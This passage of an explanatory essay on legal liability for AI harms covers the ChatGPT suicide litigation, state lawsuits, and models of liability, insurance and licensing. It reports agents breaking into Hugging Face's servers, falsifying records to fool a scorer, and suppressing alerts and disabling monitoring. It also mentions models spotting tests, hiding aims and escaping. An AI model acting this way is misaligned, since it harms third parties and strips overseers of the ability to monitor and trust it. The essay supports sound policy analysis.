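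OpenAI's defence blames an existing illness and the way Adam used the product, so it uses neither of the two excuses. AB 316 would not prevent these arguments, because they concern causation and another person's fault. The referrals are relevant but can't settle the matter, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline in one message and undermine that advice in the next. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts leave open whether he would have died without ChatGPT, but they also make the safeguards more important, since people at risk are the ones who need them.

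What the parents have to prove depends on whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, they can rely on *strict liability*, under which a company pays for harm from a defective design even if it was careful. If it is a service, they have to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. The rushed launch would matter much more in a negligence case, because under strict liability a jury mainly considers whether the design was defective, not whether commercial pressure made it so. George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026) notes that some people consider American product liability law "highly punitive", which helps explain why OpenAI would prefer ChatGPT to be classed as a service.

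No court had settled that question for ChatGPT when the first important ruling in the case came. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined Raine with 11 other ChatGPT cases on 3 February and paused all of them until a judge could take over the group. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order covered only how the courts would handle the cases, not who was responsible for Adam's death. Focal News reports in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) that by 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases under Judge Ethan Schulman, and the two sides still disagreed about products and services.

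Rulings in similar cases have been modestly encouraging for the families. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's case against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward, and at that stage declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The judge also kept the company's two founders in the case because they were personally involved in the product, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Tech Justice Law Project. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether they were liable. Another federal judge refused to delay a case against OpenAI over a murder and suicide while a state court heard a similar one, Courthouse News reports in *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

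### Why OpenAI didn't have to report the intrusion

Courts can only deal with harm that somebody knows about. Booth reports that OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose the Hugging Face intrusion. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose serious incidents, but according to Booth, only those that could kill or seriously injure over 50 people or destroy property worth over $1 billion.

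The intrusion was nowhere near that. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios. They didn't injure anyone, so SB 53's provision on a loss of control that causes death or injury doesn't apply either. The closest fit is a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The agents did falsify records, mainly to fool an automated scorer, and the developer is the first to judge whether that showed such a risk.

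New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have required developers to report any incident in which a model acted on its own initiative and gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of very serious harm, even if little harm followed. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December only after legislative leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law. Bores, who sponsored the bill, says the change followed lobbying by OpenAI, Bloomberg and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and that the original version would have required OpenAI to disclose the intrusion.

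Bores isn't neutral, because a campaign group that Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund had opposed his run for Congress. His reading of the original bill is plausible, though a company could have disputed what the intrusion showed. The final law could not have applied anyway, because it doesn't take effect until January 2027.

A threshold based on deaths and damage is a sensible way to decide how much a company should pay, but a poor way to decide which incidents it should report to regulators. If a model escapes 100 times before one escape does enormous damage, a rule that applies only to the last escape gives regulators no chance to learn from the others. Aviation has a better system. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA, with some protection from penalties.

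### What state attorneys general did next

State officials could use other laws. In late August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena over the intrusion, and others asked the company to preserve its internal documents, Axios reports. California opened an investigation in September and served its own subpoena around the start of October, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

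On 14 October, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of claiming that ChatGPT was safe when it was harmful, particularly to children. The states cite the intrusion as evidence that agents can commit computer crimes against a user's wishes, and Iowa makes a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

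These lawsuits combine the two accounts of danger. The states describe both rogue agents and a company rushing from one release to the next with too little testing. They cite OpenAI's failure to provide the computing power it promised for safety research, and they present its models' sycophancy as a way to keep people using them. A prosecutor does not need to decide which danger is greater, because the same company is responsible for both the agents and the release schedule.

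California's case is more directly about the intrusion. On 16 November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI for deceiving the public and for creating a *public nuisance*, a legal term for conduct that endangers or interferes with the community at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

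By using the word "knowingly", Bonta blames OpenAI for deciding to develop the models, so his legal argument doesn't depend on anybody having foreseen this particular attack. A drunk driver is likewise to blame for deciding to drive, even if he didn't foresee the particular crash.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He is right that other laboratories face it, given the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google. But American courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugboats without working radios missed a storm warning and lost the barges they were towing. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a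 sensible precaution.

Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. He cites its October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise. Courts should be able to use such admissions. But when reporting is voluntary, a company that publishes its failures gives its opponents evidence that it could have kept from them. A legal duty to report would remove the advantage of hiding failures, because all companies would have to disclose them.

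### Adding liability to the race model

The earlier model of a race can show how much difference the threat of paying compensation might make. In its basic version, each firm puts a share *x* of its effort into speed, the winner gets a prize *V* unless its system causes a disaster, and the probability of disaster is also *x*. Suppose a firm that causes a disaster must also pay *L* in compensation.

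Winning is then worth (1 − *x*)*V* − *xL* on average. A little more speed still raises a firm's chance of winning at the same rate, but the added danger now costs it *V* + *L* in the one case in *n* where it wins. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2x}\,\bigl[(1-x)V-xL\bigr]=\frac{V+L}{n}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad x=\frac{n-1}{(2n-1)(1+L/V)}$$

| Compensation | 2 firms | 5 firms | 10 firms |
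|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 44% | 47% |
| Equal to the prize | 17% | 22% | 24% |
| Three times the prize | 8% | 11% | 12% |
| Ten times the prize | 3% | 4% | 4% |

With five firms, compensation equal to the prize halves the risk, and compensation of three times the prize cuts it to a quarter. Liability works better here than a shared loss, which cut the risk only to 29% when it equalled the prize. When every firm suffers from a disaster, a rival's mistake can still hurt a firm that slows down. Under liability, a firm that loses the race owes nothing, so it has less reason to fear a rival winning.

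In the model with five firms, each firm's expected profit stays at a ninth of *V* however large the liability *L* is, because the firms become just careful enough to offset the payments. This result depends on the model's assumption that firms lose nothing by delaying, which real companies would dispute.

Firms respond to the amount they expect to pay, so an excuse that works half the time halves *L* in the same formula. If compensation is three times the prize but firms expect to escape it in half of all cases, five firms settle at a risk of 18% instead of 11%. Laws like AB 316 can therefore make firms more careful before anything goes wrong, even if no victim ever relies on them.

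### When the damage exceeds what a firm owns

With five firms, reducing the risk to 1% would require compensation of about 43 times the prize. If the prize were worth $1 trillion, that would be $43 trillion, more than the United States produces in a year. A court could award that much, but a firm that owned $500 billion could pay only $500 billion, and shareholders don't normally have to make up the difference. If each firm owned that amount, the risk would stay at about 30% whether the court awarded $500 billion or $43 trillion.

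Economists call a firm *judgment-proof* if it cannot pay the damages it might owe. The problem is worst for the competitors with the fewest assets, and a company struggling to catch up may also have the strongest reason to take risks. No damages could be awarded after a disaster that killed everyone, because no court would be left.

In 2024 the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts get around part of this problem by awarding extra damages after small accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose a type of agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a minor accident that reveals the same fault. The expected catastrophic damage is $10 billion. If courts charged $100 billion for each minor accident, the developer would expect to pay that $10 billion while it still had the money. The Hugging Face intrusion would be a natural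 test case. But a court would need to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and Carlsmith's low and high guesses gave results that differed by a factor of 40.

### Strict liability, insurance and licensing

Strict liability answers Matthias directly, because the victim doesn't have to show that anyone could have predicted the harm. It also gives companies a reason to consider whether to build a dangerous system at all, which negligence law tends not to do. A company that takes all reasonable care isn't negligent, however many dangerous systems it builds, but under strict liability it still pays for the harm they cause.

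If the main danger is the industry's incentives, liability is a good remedy for harms that companies can afford, such as most cyberattacks and the deaths of individual users, because it makes companies pay for harm that would otherwise fall on others. It is less useful if the main danger is a rogue AI. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that extra care wouldn't be enough, liability could help only by persuading companies not to build superintelligence. But a company that expects either to succeed or to be destroyed along with everyone else has little reason to fear liability.

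Compulsory insurance would make a company pay before a disaster. Insurers could charge careless developers more, which would give them a reason to improve every year, and could require inspections as a condition of cover. But insurance might cover only a small part of the damage, because an AI catastrophe could cost hundreds of times what the US nuclear industry's scheme covers. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators buy private insurance and contribute to a joint fund after a serious accident. Together these cover roughly $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond that limit, and Congress has to decide what to do about the rest.

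Insurers also need to know which companies are riskier. If the main danger is that companies rush, insurers could look at staffing, monitoring and how long a company tests its models. If the main danger is a model with a hidden aim, they could learn little from its record of good behaviour, and the premium would be close to a guess. Insurers compete for customers too, so an insurer that asked fewer questions might win business from a stricter one unless the law set minimum standards.

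Licensing doesn't depend on what a company can pay. Suppose a regulator could measure *x* in the race model and refused permission to any firm above 5%. All five firms would go up to the limit, since each would still gain from a little more speed, and the risk would be 5% however poor they were. No firm would lose its place by being careful, because its rivals would face the same limit. Licensing is therefore especially attractive if the main danger is the industry's incentives, as long as the regulator stays independent and foreign competitors don't escape the rule. The 737 MAX shows how relying on a company to check its own work can compromise that independence. The US Federal Aviation Administration had to certify the airliner before it could carry passengers, but it had delegated much of that work to Boeing's own employees.

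If the main danger is a rogue AI, a regulator would find it much harder to know when to grant a licence. Models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, so a model with bad aims might pass. The regulator could respond by refusing to license any model above a certain level of ability until researchers found a better test. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares want, and neither insurance nor liability can require it.

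The timing of the licence would also matter. Aircraft and medicines mainly endanger the public once customers start using them, but nearly all the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a model that OpenAI never meant to release. A licence for products alone would not have covered that model. Booth reports that, at the time of the attack, no law governed the security of models that companies use internally.
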